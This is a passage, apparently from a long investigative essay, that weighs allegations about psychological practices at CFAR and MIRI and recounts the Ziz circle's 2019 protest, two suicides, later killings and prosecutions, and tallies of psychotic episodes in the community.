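Everyone Alexander talked to had some other risk factor, either a personal or family history or recreational drug use at doses that would explain the episode. As Davis had suggested, Vassar tended to befriend such people, and he was often close by when they fell ill because he had strong opinions about their treatment. Alexander found one case in which Vassar had recommended a drug that made a bad situation slightly worse. Alexander apologized to Vassar and Taylor, and told readers to believe Taylor's second essay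 wherever it differed from his own comment.

This withdraws far more than the update to his original comment did. Alexander still worried that Vassar used high-pressure, cult-like tactics to recruit people he wanted something from. One reader objected that a patient's earlier illness does not excuse a bad therapist. That is a fair warning against treating a risk factor as the whole explanation, but the reader knew none of the people involved, and Alexander had talked to many of them. A later commenter linked to a post alleging that some of them had lied to Alexander, though it identified no specific lie.

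Alexander left the retraction deep in the thread while he asked Vassar and Taylor whether they wanted a more public apology. A longtime MIRI donor complained that Alexander's original comment had diverted people from the more important question of whether MIRI and CFAR were healthy organizations. PhoenixFriend's other claims addressed that question.

### PhoenixFriend's claims and the replies

| PhoenixFriend's claim | Replies | Status |
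|---|---|---|
| Junior staff could hardly avoid debugging by leaders, who could avoid it themselves | Tyre and Kingsley avoided it easily. Sabien found the claim exaggerated but not absurd. Salamon knew of at least three people who had little choice. | True for some staff |
| Staff had to attend circling sessions | Sabien stayed away for months and then had to return. Salamon endorsed his account. | True |
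| Psychedelic use was common among leaders and spread by imitation | Tyre, Sabien and Kingsley saw no encouragement. Another colleague said some staff had used psychedelics. | Some private use; the rest is in dispute |
| CFAR's "goal factoring" came largely from Leverage's Connection Theory | Salamon had taught an earlier version before Anders taught at CFAR. He then developed it. | Partly true of its origin, misleading about the method |
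| Leaders could refuse a technique for resolving disagreements, but junior staff who refused seemed dishonest | Sabien found this believable. Salamon guessed that such asymmetries existed and were no worse than elsewhere. | Plausible |
| Staff felt pressure to defer to Salamon | Salamon agreed. Sabien had noticed something milder. | True |
| Staff grew apart from family and friends and looked down on "normies" | Sabien, Kingsley and Salamon all had a different experience. | No support from colleagues |
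| CFAR and MIRI seemed to be the only places worth working | Sabien had argued against this attitude. Salamon saw some truth in the claim. | Partly true |
| Leaders cast colleagues as characters in stories to assign blame | Sabien called this false. Salamon recalled one such conversation and some repeated conflicts. | Doubtful as a general practice |
| Staff idolized the founders and developed no new techniques for years | Sabien agreed about the techniques. Kingsley did not venerate the founders. | Partly true |
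| Nobody knew whether the rules of a party or a workplace applied at events | Sabien had not noticed this but found it credible. | Plausible |

The comparison with Leverage is limited. Goal factoring and Connection Theory both start from what an action is for, but most people could do goal factoring alone in an afternoon. Someone applying to medical school, for example, might list status, a good income and helping people as their goals, then look for other ways to achieve each. Connection Theory required a facilitator to catalog a person's values over several sessions lasting ten hours or more, according to a commenter who had learned goal factoring from Anders.

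### Debugging by managers

Tyre compared the debugger's role at CFAR to a midwife's, because the debugger helped someone understand a problem rather than doing something to them. He had sought out most of his own sessions and could end them when he was tired or the subject was too sensitive. He estimated that he had a deep conversation with Salamon, or a lesson in some mental technique, about once every four months. Sometimes he debugged her. Sabien recalled fewer than five sessions with less senior colleagues in three years, and had never been the one pushing for them.

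Salamon said she had also chosen her own sessions freely, but she could think of at least three people who had "a lot of debugging sort of forced on them". It was visibly part of what CFAR expected of them, either in their jobs or in check-in meetings, and she counted it as forced even though they hadn't clearly complained. She called it predictably harmful, said she regretted it, and thought it had been more common in CFAR's early years. She believed that many others had mostly escaped it, but was unsure about a fair number of people. For an organization as small as CFAR, three cases are a lot, even over several years.

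Salamon went further after a colleague tried to correct her. She had written elsewhere in the thread that Taylor's essay spoke for her, and the colleague worried that readers would take this as agreement with everything in it. The colleague said that about three people had held jobs that involved troubling forms of debugging, but that debugging was otherwise rare, voluntary and fairly mutual. The colleague guessed that for every two times they had debugged Salamon, she had debugged them three times.

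Salamon accepted that her first comment had misled people, but replied that this version understated how many people the problem had affected and how bad it sometimes was. An early, peripheral staff member had left CFAR for a mental institution. She said that stress at work and an existing condition the person had not told CFAR about had definitely contributed, and that debugging and CFAR's "trials" (apparently trial periods for new staff) plausibly had too. She also knew of "real scarring" among people other than the original three, though she thought Leverage had done considerably more harm.

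Salamon's admission deserves a lot of weight because she had good reason not to make it. She didn't say that debugging had made the person ill, and the admission doesn't establish that it had. But it shows why denials from people who joined later can't settle the matter. Tyre wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody who had ever been on CFAR's staff had had a psychotic episode, but he may not have known about someone who left years before he arrived. Both statements may also be accurate, since Salamon didn't say whether the early staff member was psychotic.

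PhoenixFriend also alleged that Salamon spoke of "implanting an engine of desperation" in the people she debugged. Salamon was sure she had not described it that way. She had talked about getting in touch with one's "quiet desperation", which she thought of as already present in people. The phrase comes from Henry David Thoreau. Tyre had never heard the phrase about an engine, but remembered that Salamon once considered quiet desperation an effective state to think and act from.

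Salamon had also led many people through "internal double crux", a conversation between conflicting parts of one's mind, about human extinction. People often reacted strongly when they felt, and didn't just believe, that "we might all die". So although she rejected PhoenixFriend's wording, she agreed that she had used psychological exercises to put people in touch with desperation and fear. Such an exercise might help someone who had asked for it face a belief they already held, but it would be much riskier for an employee who couldn't easily say no.

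### Circling as part of the job

Sabien's experience is the best evidence that circling was compulsory. He recalled that the staff had built up deep trust and could safely talk about very intimate subjects. Then several new people joined without any orientation, and CFAR expected everyone to stay just as open in front of them. He boycotted the sessions for several months, until he learned that he had to return because circling was part of the job. Salamon thought his description was probably more accurate than hers would be.

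PhoenixFriend wrote that the whole point of circling was to make someone emotionally vulnerable. Sabien and Salamon disagreed. Salamon thought the point was to talk openly about what people usually leave unsaid, including how the conversation is going. But Sabien agreed that vulnerability was often the result, and that junior staff often had to be vulnerable in front of leaders who perhaps did not have their best interests at heart. Salamon said a person might not know how to avoid being vulnerable. Participants may stay silent or ignore a question, but she had heard people complain that their faces gave them away.

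Sabien was an experienced employee in charge of CFAR's main product, and even he could hold out for only a few months. A new employee would have found it harder to refuse. This makes PhoenixFriend's complaint about the privacy of one's own mind more credible. Sabien himself said the complaint had "the ring of truth". Salamon guessed that CFAR had invaded its employees' mental privacy considerably more than a standard workplace would, though she thought most of them had not experienced it as PhoenixFriend did.

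Orthonormal, the former MIRI researcher, also remembered CFAR's "Circling phase" as one of several enthusiasms that had gone too far. Orthonormal thought CFAR had harmed people unintentionally, citing how quickly they burned out and left, which hurt the organization. High turnover makes a deliberate scheme to keep people dependent less likely. It also suggests that the people who had the worst time may have left before colleagues such as Tyre could learn much about them.

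### Why therapists avoid dual relationships

Salamon wrote that she had missed a danger long covered by the ethical guidelines for therapy. Therapists call it a dual or multiple relationship, in which the therapist also has another role in the client's life, such as employer or teacher. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to avoid a second role if it is reasonably likely to impair their judgment, or to exploit or harm the client. It does not forbid every overlap, since a therapist in a small town can hardly avoid meeting clients at the store.

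A narrower rule in the same code is closer to CFAR's situation. A degree program that requires its students to have therapy must let them choose a therapist who has no connection with the program, and the teachers who grade them may not provide it. Debugging and circling were not therapy, but they could involve equally private disclosures, and at CFAR the listener might decide what work the speaker did next or whether to keep them on.

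An employee who admits to being exhausted, or to doubting the organization's mission, cannot expect a manager to forget it at the next review. Refusing to talk is risky too, because it may look like dishonesty or a lack of commitment, particularly at an organization that teaches people to examine themselves. The manager also has a stake in the result. A manager with a workshop to run may see an employee's reluctance to work on weekends as a mental block to remove, when a neutral helper might find it reasonable.

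The employee then has a reason to report that the session helped, so even a kind manager may not find out that it did harm. Salamon similarly wrote that "something pretty powerfully bad sometimes happens" when people look deep inside themselves while believing they must please someone who is watching and has power over them. She said that in future she would avoid extensive debugging between managers and the people they manage. She also thought being debugged by someone with power over her would be bad for the integrity of her mind.

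### Circling with job seekers

Salamon applied the same reasoning to AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), the workshops that helped MIRI find recruits. CFAR's *May Newsletter* from 2019 invited computer scientists to one such program and told them they needed no previous experience with AI risk or rationality. Some participants came because they wanted a job. Salamon now thinks it was a mistake to use circling there the way CFAR did. She also said circling had "huge upsides" at AIRCS, and guessed it would be fine at similar programs less directly about recruiting if the facilitator was good.

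An applicant whom MIRI did not hire described one of these workshops on LessWrong. A commenter was sorry that the applicant had to pretend the event was casual when it affected both money and employment. The commenter had often felt the same tension at rationalist gatherings in the Bay Area and at EA events elsewhere, where people try to ignore how much a conversation may affect their chances of being hired. But the commenter also thought that most participants enjoyed the workshops and handled this tension better than the applicant had. Kmett, the MIRI researcher, had been to eight or ten of the workshops.

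The staff did take precautions. According to the applicant, Salamon told participants not to discuss AI safety in any detail with people who had not said they wanted to hear about it, because many people panic when they understand the risks. This rule is sensible among friends, but it protects someone hoping to work at MIRI much less, because they can hardly ask not to hear about AI safety.

An applicant is in some ways in a weaker position than an employee, because they have no contract and little idea of what the organization considers normal. PhoenixFriend made a similar complaint about CFAR's parties, saying that a guest might not know whether they were there for fun, in a job interview or defending themselves against an accusation. Sabien had not felt this himself but said CFAR had "absolutely blurred the line" between workshops, the parties after them and events for former participants.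 He thought CFAR was ten times more likely than a standard startup to leave someone unsure whether they were at work.

### Deference to Salamon

Salamon agreed that people at CFAR had deferred to her too much, and described how she had caused this without consciously meaning to. She would withhold her own opinion, listen carefully to the other person's, and mention evidence that undermined it. When they came up with a new view, she did this again, without ever showing her own reasoning. Eventually they deferred to her instead of holding "stubborn opinions" she didn't know how to change, which on some level was what she wanted.

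Tyre had made large changes to his direction at Salamon's suggestion without really understanding why. They both came to think this was bad, though he did not feel that it had seriously harmed him and thought young people often follow role models this way. Sabien had noticed a milder effect, in which class ideas that Salamon liked flourished, while the author of an idea she found dull could carry on working on it alone. He blamed nobody, and had several times seen her try hard to keep her reactions from swaying people. Another commenter suggested that Sabien and PhoenixFriend had seen the same thing, but that Sabien felt less pressure from it.

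PhoenixFriend's strangest claim was that leaders practiced "narrativemancy", in which they compared a conflict at work to a fairy tale or myth, gave each colleague a part in it, and drew confident conclusions about who was to blame. Sabien said this read like a tabloid story. The closest thing he remembered was some talks in which a colleague had theorized about narratives. Kingsley had come across the word, but not as the name of a technique that CFAR taught or used. Salamon recalled at least one "over-the-top" conversation that roughly fit the description, and some repeated conflicts, but thought the general claim was mostly or almost entirely false.

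But she confessed to something similar elsewhere in the thread. A board member asked what she had meant by agreeing with an earlier description of CFAR as corrupt. She replied that CFAR had fallen far short of a sincere attempt to make people more rational, though nobody had embezzled money and reasonable observers would probably place it in the less corrupt half of comparable nonprofits. She held herself responsible for much of this failure, because she had been "manipulating the staff of CFAR by giving them narratives" about how particular tasks would help to save the world.

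She gave different people different narratives and used their reactions to create new ones. She didn't say anything she believed to be false, but she held back information to keep others from affecting CFAR's plans in ways she couldn't predict. In her view, her colleagues went along with it partly because it was easier and partly because it made all of them feel important.

This is less bizarre than what PhoenixFriend described, but it may have affected more people. It would have been hard for any one colleague to notice, because each heard a different story. Salamon may have been too hard on herself. Many managers emphasize whatever they think will motivate a particular employee, and she thought such behavior was common in other organizations, though managers don't usually tell people that the survival of humanity depends on the task.

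### Why colleagues remembered CFAR differently

PhoenixFriend repeatedly used the phrase "rank-and-file", which Tyre considered misleading to the point of dishonesty. CFAR never had more than 10 or 11 people, and they took turns leading projects, so someone might give a colleague instructions at one workshop and take them at the next. Sabien agreed that the organization had been fairly equal for much of his time there. But he added that it was least equal during roughly the same periods when circling and intense one-on-one conversations were most common.

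Another former staff member thought the group had a social hierarchy, whatever its official structure. This person admired Sabien and Tyre for treating everyone as equals. The staff member recalled being resentful and distrustful at the time, and said that people who saw themselves as victims tended to end up at the bottom. If that is right, Sabien and Tyre were among the people least likely to notice the problem. The same person did not consider CFAR a cult, and thought its norms were about as good as those of an average EA organization.

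People may also hide things from colleagues who would object. Sabien said this had happened to him with the abusive man in CFAR's circle, who never grossly misbehaved in front of him. Others who had seen the man's behavior assumed Sabien already knew, so they didn't tell him. Sabien suspected the man had used him as a shield, perhaps unconsciously.

The evidence about psychedelics is similarly divided. Tyre said that neither Salamon nor either executive director had ever told him they had taken them. The only conversations he could recall about the drugs were ones in which CFAR told its staff not to discuss them with workshop participants and ones in which Salamon called them destabilizing. Sabien had heard one colleague talk about a personal experience, quietly and outside work. Someone familiar with CFAR's instructor training confirmed that some staff had used psychedelics, but said the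 organization never advocated them because they often harm people.

However, a guest instructor who was around CFAR in 2014 and 2015 said that what they had seen and heard supported several of PhoenixFriend's claims, including this one. A full-time employee from those years, apparently Kingsley, replied that he had seen no major peer pressure. He added that an exceptionally bad working relationship between Salamon and one colleague could have given an outsider the wrong impression of the whole organization. It therefore looks very unlikely that CFAR had an official policy of encouraging psychedelics. It is harder to determine whether several leaders used them privately, because their illegality and the rule against discussing them with participants gave people good reason to be discreet.

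The published replies may also be somewhat tougher on PhoenixFriend than they were first meant to be. Salamon's first draft emphasized what she thought was true in the comment. A colleague asked her to change it, saying that readers who skimmed it would think worse of CFAR than they should, which would be unfair to everyone else who had worked there. Salamon thought the request was reasonable and added more of her disagreements, but she worried that this made the reply less welcoming to someone who was probably finding it hard to speak. She also thought PhoenixFriend had seen real things that many of the people downvoting the comment had not.

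### What CFAR changed

Salamon said the forced debugging had basically stopped by 2021. She partly credited Pete Michaud, who had become executive director and made CFAR better structured and less centered on her. CFAR had since adopted what she called a "holocracy", which divides authority among roles rather than a chain of managers, and she thought this left few imbalances of power. She was also showing people her opinions and the reasons for them, which she thought made it easier to disagree with her.

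These changes address the right problem, but a flat structure is not enough. CFAR had called itself egalitarian before, and some people had still felt powerless. In 2021 she was also still the person whose judgment everyone respected. An independent counselor would have been a more direct remedy. One commenter suggested that MIRI and CFAR hire a psychologist from outside the rationalist community to talk regularly with their employees. Another recommended a type of program common in Australia, in which employees see an outside counselor who normally can't tell the employer what they say.

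CFAR already trained its workshop mentors to avoid causing psychological harm. The colleague who had corrected Salamon said the training emphasized this so heavily because harm had sometimes happened anyway, and that avoiding harm was the skill the community should most fear losing if CFAR closed. Salamon agreed that CFAR had put a lot of effort into this and had learned something. But the training was mainly meant to protect participants, who went home after a few days, and the worst cases she described were among the staff.

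CFAR also held a staff reunion in 2021. The former employee who had described the social hierarchy attended, and thought afterward that Salamon was less avoidant and controlling than before and was asking for feedback. Sabien had declined his invitation because he could not convince himself that he would be safe or welcome. After reading the former employee's account, he increasingly thought that declining had been a mistake.

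There was also a postmortem weekend, which may have been the same event. In a later LessWrong discussion, someone who had attended could not recall anyone publishing the results, though there had been many conversations in person. A former guest instructor who had not been invited said CFAR should get no credit for private discussion without visible improvement, and the attendee thought that was fair.

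### The new workshops and the missing survey

CFAR went quiet after 2020 and became active again in mid-2025. That December, CFAR (2025) published a series of posts on what it had changed its mind about, what it was keeping and what it was now trying to do. In *What's going on at CFAR*, Salamon asked readers whether the organization had helped or harmed them, and invited them to guess at its blind spots. This was the kind of public discussion the postmortem had lacked, although it began five years after CFAR's most active period ended.

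The new, more modest CFAR wants people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it does not want to look like the only place where such work happens. The name at least symbolically answers the complaint that staff saw nowhere else worth going. When CFAR announced a test workshop in 2025, it said it would treat people as "organic wholes" and try not to trample on them with its rationality practices.

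CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* reports that the first main workshop since 2022 "went quite well". A second followed in early 2026, and Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced another for September 30 to October 4. Outside accounts are still rare. One attendee wrote *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* partly because there was surprisingly little information online about what happens at one. Most of PhoenixFriend's complaints were about how CFAR treats the people who work there, and a good workshop for visitors is little evidence about that.

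In 2021 Salamon admitted that she might be wrong about how much forced debugging there had been, because people with power easily underestimate what it is like to lack it. She offered to collect the email addresses of CFAR's past and present staff for anyone who wanted to survey them, ideally someone the staff trusted to keep their answers anonymous and post the totals on LessWrong. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. A few dozen replies could have shown whether her count of three was about right or much too low. Her 2025 request for comments was a poor substitute, because former employees who had found it hard to contradict her would have had to do so in public.

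## The group around Ziz, two suicides and the 2019 protest

In 2019, four people in masks and black robes protested against CFAR at one of its events, and sheriff's deputies arrested them. They belonged to a small circle around Ziz LaSota, the blogger whose writing Alexander later used as evidence against Vassar. Taylor knew Ziz and heard from her about one of the two suicides. Taylor later wrote that people had covered up the causes of both. Outsiders call the circle the "Zizians" and link it to six violent deaths, all after Taylor published her essays.

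### The break with CFAR

The fullest account from inside the circle is by Gwen Danielson, one of the four protesters, who left the group in March 2022. In *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character*, a LessWrong post from the first half of 2026, Danielson recalls meeting Ziz at Berkeley meetups in 2016. Danielson lived on a sailboat, and in January 2017 Ziz offered to pay the docking fees in return for a place on board. They then founded Rationalist Fleet to house people cheaply on boats, so that residents could work on AI safety instead of taking corporate jobs. Danielson closed it in 2019.

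Ziz's early blog posts were about how to trust oneself and act wholeheartedly. Danielson considers them partly a continuation of CFAR's ideals. Rationalists at the time commonly used penalties to force themselves to work, and the posts were also a reply to this habit. Ziz thought real altruism came from the heart and that self-restraint did not strengthen it. She often explained this using "light side" Sith, *Star Wars* characters who combine the Jedi's altruism with passion and a desire for power.

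Danielson and Ziz both came to believe that the community had gone bad, but for different reasons. Danielson thought it was inefficient and stagnant. Ziz was most concerned about an allegation that MIRI had paid a blackmailer to suppress accusations of statutory rape. Danielson still considers the payment a fact but has no strong opinion on whether the abuse that the protesters accused MIRI of hiding took place. A commenter replied that MIRI had paid a fairly small sum to end more than six months of harassment by a man who impersonated its staff and sent police to their homes. Another commenter had heard secondhand that the man was a former employee who wanted his donations back.

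Ziz also had a personal grievance. By her own account, she asked Salamon whether she was likely to be "net negative", meaning that her work on AI safety would do more harm than good, and Salamon said yes. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor instead says that community leaders urged Ziz to take the possibility seriously, partly because Ziz was willing to reveal damaging information.

### Good minds, threats and brain halves

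Most of the circle's ideas were extreme versions of ideas that other rationalists held. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes "taking ideas seriously" as a virtue in the community, meaning that a person who accepts a belief should notice everything it implies and act on it. Ziz did this with morality. She reserved the word "good" for people who try to benefit all sentient life without favoring beings like themselves, and her friends were typically vegan to show that such people could exist.

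According to notes on Ziz's blog by a commenter under Danielson's post, Ziz thought that every mind was permanently either good or "nongood", and that each had made this choice outside ordinary time. She later called nongood minds "cancer". Danielson says that after 2019 Ziz mostly believed that any moral flaw was a sign of eventual total betrayal, and could imagine trusting only vegans. Danielson largely shared this view until they moved to a small town across the country, where people who ate meat kept treating them kindly for no selfish reason Danielson could find. This suggests that the belief survived partly because its holders had so little contact with other people.

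Ziz's views on threats came from decision theory. Yudkowsky had argued that an agent should choose as if it were setting a policy that others can predict, such as never giving in to blackmail. According to the commenter's notes, Ziz concluded that one should never back down from a confrontation with evil, because refusing to back down would bring about a world in which the challenge had never been made.

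This policy depends on the other party predicting it reliably. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. A driver who never swerves loses nothing if the challenger foresees this and stays away, but otherwise loses 10. Never swerving is therefore better than always swerving only if it deters more than nine challengers in ten. The policy works in the textbook puzzles because the other party can predict the agent almost perfectly. The commenter noted that Ziz recommended it even when the other party could not. A landlord or a police officer usually has no idea that someone follows an unusual decision theory.

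The same reasoning made MIRI's alleged payment look like a betrayal, since an organization that studied how to resist blackmail had apparently given in to it. But one commenter on Danielson's post did not recall MIRI promising never to pay. He thought that some readers had drawn extremely confident conclusions from Yudkowsky's theory and then tried to enforce them on others. He guessed that the payment was between $20,000 and $60,000, and argued that the man could have earned far more in a technology job, so the payment gave nobody a reason to copy him. Another commenter objected that people who make threats often have poor alternatives and might find that sum attractive.

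Danielson devised the circle's theory of the brain but has not published it, and says the versions online distort it. As Taylor understood it, each half of the brain is a separate person. Members tried to tell the two apart by putting one half to sleep at a time, with one eye closed and the other open. The practice could deprive them of sleep, a danger Taylor recognized from her own breakdown. Brennan thinks it probably made it harder for members to reason clearly, and so to notice that the theory was wrong.

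### Maia Pasek and Jay Winterford

Taylor's account of Maia Pasek's death is entirely secondhand. Ziz told her about it sometime in 2018 or 2019, after making her promise secrecy and saying that the story contained an infohazard. As Taylor remembers it, Ziz said that Pasek had been experimenting with sleeping one half of the brain at a time, and had decided that one half was good and the other selfish, though willing to cooperate with minds that reasoned as it did. The halves came into conflict, and one committed in advance to ending Pasek's life under certain conditions. Pasek later announced that these conditions had been met, and died by suicide.

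Taylor's account originally gave no location, but she later added a note that, according to a commenter, Pasek had been in Poland at the time and not with Ziz. Ziz therefore probably didn't witness the death either. Another commenter pointed out that her explanation had no independent source. Pasek may well have understood the crisis in these terms, but people in severe distress often describe it in their friends' language, so the story is better evidence of what the circle believed than of why Pasek died.

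Taylor knew less about Jay Winterford's suicide in 2020, which she heard about months afterward. She doesn't describe Winterford as a member of Ziz's circle. Winterford's last blog post, which had since been removed from the site, gave some evidence of Winterford's state of mind. Winterford described its contents as an infohazard. Taylor linked to an archived copy in her first essay. She says the only response was indirect, from someone who wanted to make clear that no central figure at MIRI had invented Roko's basilisk.

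### The claim of a cover-up

In December 2021 Taylor wrote that people had made "distributed attempts" to hide the causes of both deaths by treating them as infohazards. Her best evidence was that she had done this herself. She had told a friend what Ziz said, then decided this was a mistake and asked the friend not to repeat it. Years later she realized she was helping to conceal how someone had died, and she screamed in horror. She also argued that her promise to Ziz should not have bound her, since a court could have made her testify anyway.

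She also took the lack of discussion as "strong evidence" that people were taking part in a cover-up, reasoning that a death so dramatic and mysterious would normally attract interest.

A commenter answered that the claim was almost entirely unsubstantiated, except possibly in Pasek's case, where Ziz's own circle would have done the concealing. People generally dislike talking about suicide, and neither Pasek nor Winterford was a public figure. A well-received LessWrong post about Winterford's death was written as a tribute, and the commenter did not find it odd that it didn't analyze the causes. Taylor replied that she meant a "passive distributed conspiracy", in which people direct attention away from important details without planning to.

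The commenter has the stronger argument. Silence is evidence of a cover-up only if it is much more likely when people are hiding something than when they aren't, and most communities say little in public about a suicide either way. People also have honest reasons to say little, because detailed accounts can distress the family and may encourage imitation. A "passive" conspiracy is especially hard to test because it would look exactly like ordinary reticence.

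Taylor also tried to connect Ziz's secrecy to the community's leaders. Taylor argued that because they had criticized Ziz for revealing too much, Ziz was doing as they wished when she asked for a promise, though they might not have approved of this particular use of secrecy. The connection is weak. As the commenter noted, Salamon had only answered a question from Ziz, and nothing suggests that Salamon or anyone at MIRI wanted Pasek's death kept quiet. By the time Taylor wrote, Ziz had also published the supposed infohazard on her own blog, on a page she called an "Infohazardous Glossary".

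One piece of Taylor's evidence supports a milder version of her claim. She asked someone who had been with her early in her psychosis what would have happened if she had died. By her account, this person confirmed that people would probably have kept most of the relevant information off the internet, partly to protect reputations and partly on the excuse that looking too closely might drive others insane. This is one person's guess about something that didn't happen, but it shows that people could use the idea of an infohazard as a respectable reason to avoid an embarrassing subject.

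The label also prevented a useful warning. If Ziz's account was even roughly right, Pasek had become dangerously ill while using a technique that others in the circle were also trying. They and their friends had good reason to want to know this, and a promise of secrecy made it less likely they would hear in time. The lesson, not to carry out novel experiments on one's own brain, evidently wasn't obvious to people who were already doing so, though the commenter thought it "too obvious to say out loud".

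### The protest at Westminster Woods

On the afternoon of November 15, 2019, former CFAR workshop participants were arriving for a reunion at Westminster Woods, a camp in Sonoma County, California. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office reported in *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019) that protesters blocked both entrances with a small bus and a box truck, so that nobody could leave. They wore black hooded robes, gloves and masks. Two carried walkie-talkies, one had a body camera and one had pepper spray. SFist (2019) reported that a group of children was on the camp's ropes course at the time.

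The county sent a SWAT team, a helicopter and a bomb squad because someone had reported a person with a gun. Officers evacuated about 50 people, including about 36 in an armored vehicle. They searched the property and found no one with a gun. Deputies arrested Ziz, Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Somni Leatham on charges that included felony child endangerment and false imprisonment. The deputies described the four as uncooperative throughout.

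Danielson calls the event a "peaceful but annoying protest" and says someone "SWATted" them, meaning made a false report to bring armed police. According to one LessWrong commenter, the group said that MIRI or CFAR had called the police. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office, however, thanked the camp's staff for calling right away. The first call was about "unwanted people", and the office did not name the person who reported a gun.

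Danielson is probably right that the report of a gun was false, but it was not necessarily malicious. A frightened employee who saw masked strangers with equipment on their belts blocking the only exits could easily have mistaken something for a weapon. No public evidence shows that anyone at CFAR invented the gun. Danielson also alleges that police sexually assaulted and tortured them after the arrest, and says they have filed a lawsuit about it.

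A CFAR staff member who signed as Dan wrote afterward that three of the four had attended a CFAR workshop. CFAR had already banned two of them from the reunion because of "concerning things they've done", which he didn't specify. He said that most of their complaints about CFAR and the community were "false or hard to follow", and that people were looking into them. Danielson had hoped to give talks at the reunion on mental techniques, living in RVs and what was wrong with the community. Blocking the exits of a camp where there were children was a very bad way to get people to listen, and Danielson now regrets how they went about it.

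Other accounts of the day also need checking. On the hostile website *The Zizians*, Mojave describes five masked protesters. Deputies counted four, plus a man who said he was a reporter, whom they released. Danielson calls the website a smear and says the press has treated it as fact.

The criminal case lasted more than six years. Danielson says they no longer faced the two most serious charges when they pleaded no contest in 2026 to trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest. They maintain that they broke no law. They also believe that the arrests, and the hostility and death threats that followed, destroyed much of Ziz's remaining trust in people.

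### The killings and the prosecutions

The violence began three years after the protest. In November 2022 several of Ziz's friends were living in trucks on land in Vallejo, California, and the owner, Curtis Lind, was about to evict them. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Leatham, Borhanian and a third tenant were accused of attacking Lind with knives and a sword. Lind lost an eye and shot Borhanian dead. On December 31 someone killed the parents of Michelle Zajko, another associate of Ziz, at their home in Pennsylvania.

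In January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death, and police arrested Maximilian Snyder. On January 20 a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, pulled over a car in Vermont that Teresa Youngblut was driving with Ophelia Bauckholt as her passenger. Maland and Bauckholt died in the shooting that followed. The next month police in Maryland arrested Ziz, Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner found the three living in box trucks.

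A year after the Vermont shooting, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted seven members in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. The cases have since moved slowly:

- **Blank** left jail on bail in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Member of Zizians group linked to deaths in several states bailed out* (2026).
- **Zajko** has faced murder charges over her parents' deaths since June 2026. The district attorney said there was no "smoking gun" and that she had not acted alone, Barmann reports. Zajko had denied killing them in an open letter the year before.
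- **Youngblut** could face the death penalty if a jury convicts her of killing Maland. Her lawyers have questioned the official account of the shooting, as reported by Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*. In September a federal judge complained about the pace of the case and set another hearing for November 23, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
- **Ziz** will represent herself in a federal gun case in Maryland, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on November 12. When Danielson wrote earlier in the year, prosecutors had not charged her with any of the killings.

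Brennan argues that the violence followed directly from the belief that one should always escalate when threatened, which members had defended for years. Brennan's best example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so nobody in the group could have controlled him. But Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, and the charges also suggest more ordinary motives. The tenants were facing eviction, and Lind died a day after the district attorney identified him as the only eyewitness to the first attack.

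Danielson believes that the killings contradict Ziz's philosophy and that people around her applied it badly. Danielson mainly blames Borhanian, who is dead and can't answer, and Zajko, who they say admitted sending them a death threat. Other commenters found this hard to accept, because Ziz had written things like "Don't trust anyone over 30 with a kill count of 0". Violent talk on a blog makes Danielson's picture of her as the group's moderate less convincing, though it doesn't prove that she planned a murder.

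These deaths provide little evidence about whether debugging at CFAR or secrecy at MIRI made people ill. Taylor finished her second essay almost a year before the first attack on Lind. CFAR had banned two of the protesters by 2019, and Danielson says most of the people in the news joined the circle after March 2022. The group is closer to Aella's description of an isolated splinter with a strong leader and new norms than to Taylor's description of a workplace. The killings make Alexander's wariness of Ziz's circle look well founded. They give less support to his theory that the circle was an offshoot of Vassar's, although Danielson also traces some of Ziz's outlook to "Vassarian cynicism".

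Taylor wrote in 2021 that blaming Ziz for secrecy was scapegoating when more respected people behaved the same way. The later violence doesn't refute that complaint, but it has made the subject much harder to discuss. A LessWrong moderator left Danielson's post up but barred them from publishing more, explaining that people would be afraid to join the conversation and that he was afraid himself.

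## How many people fell ill, and whether that is unusual

Courts and police have documented the violence around Ziz, but nobody kept a comparable record of the psychotic breaks around MIRI and CFAR. The only counts come from members of the scene, who each knew a different part of it.

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor counted herself and at least three other people who went to psychiatric hospitals. At least one of the three had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it more briefly. She also described a fifth person who became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, hijacked her car and went to jail. This person had attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one about AI, but had worked for neither organization. The four or more people in PhoenixFriend's account had worked with either organization "in some capacity".

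| Source | Count | People covered | Relation to other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, October 2021 | At least four in psychiatric hospitals, one in jail | The social circle closest to MIRI and CFAR | Includes Davis |
| PhoenixFriend, 2021 | At least four psychotic episodes | People who had worked with either organization and not listened to Vassar | Up to two may be among Taylor's five |
| Tyre, 2021 | None that he knew of | Past and present CFAR staff | May not cover the early years |
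| Salamon, 2021 | One person who left for a mental institution | CFAR's early, peripheral staff | She did not specify the illness |
| Taylor, December 2021 | At least two psychoses | Former MIRI employees with no significant contact with Vassar or Ziz | May be in her first count or PhoenixFriend's |
| Salamon, 2025 | Two manic or psychotic episodes | About 1,800 people at CFAR's longer events | The later one, around 2018, may be in other counts |
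| Vassar's pseudonymous accuser, 2026 | The accuser and at least two others | People the accuser knew | May be in any of the counts |

Adding these figures could count some people twice. Three of Taylor's five had talked a lot with Vassar, so at most two of the five could also be among PhoenixFriend's four. If both accounts are accurate, seven to nine different people fell ill, or possibly more, because both accounts gave minimums.

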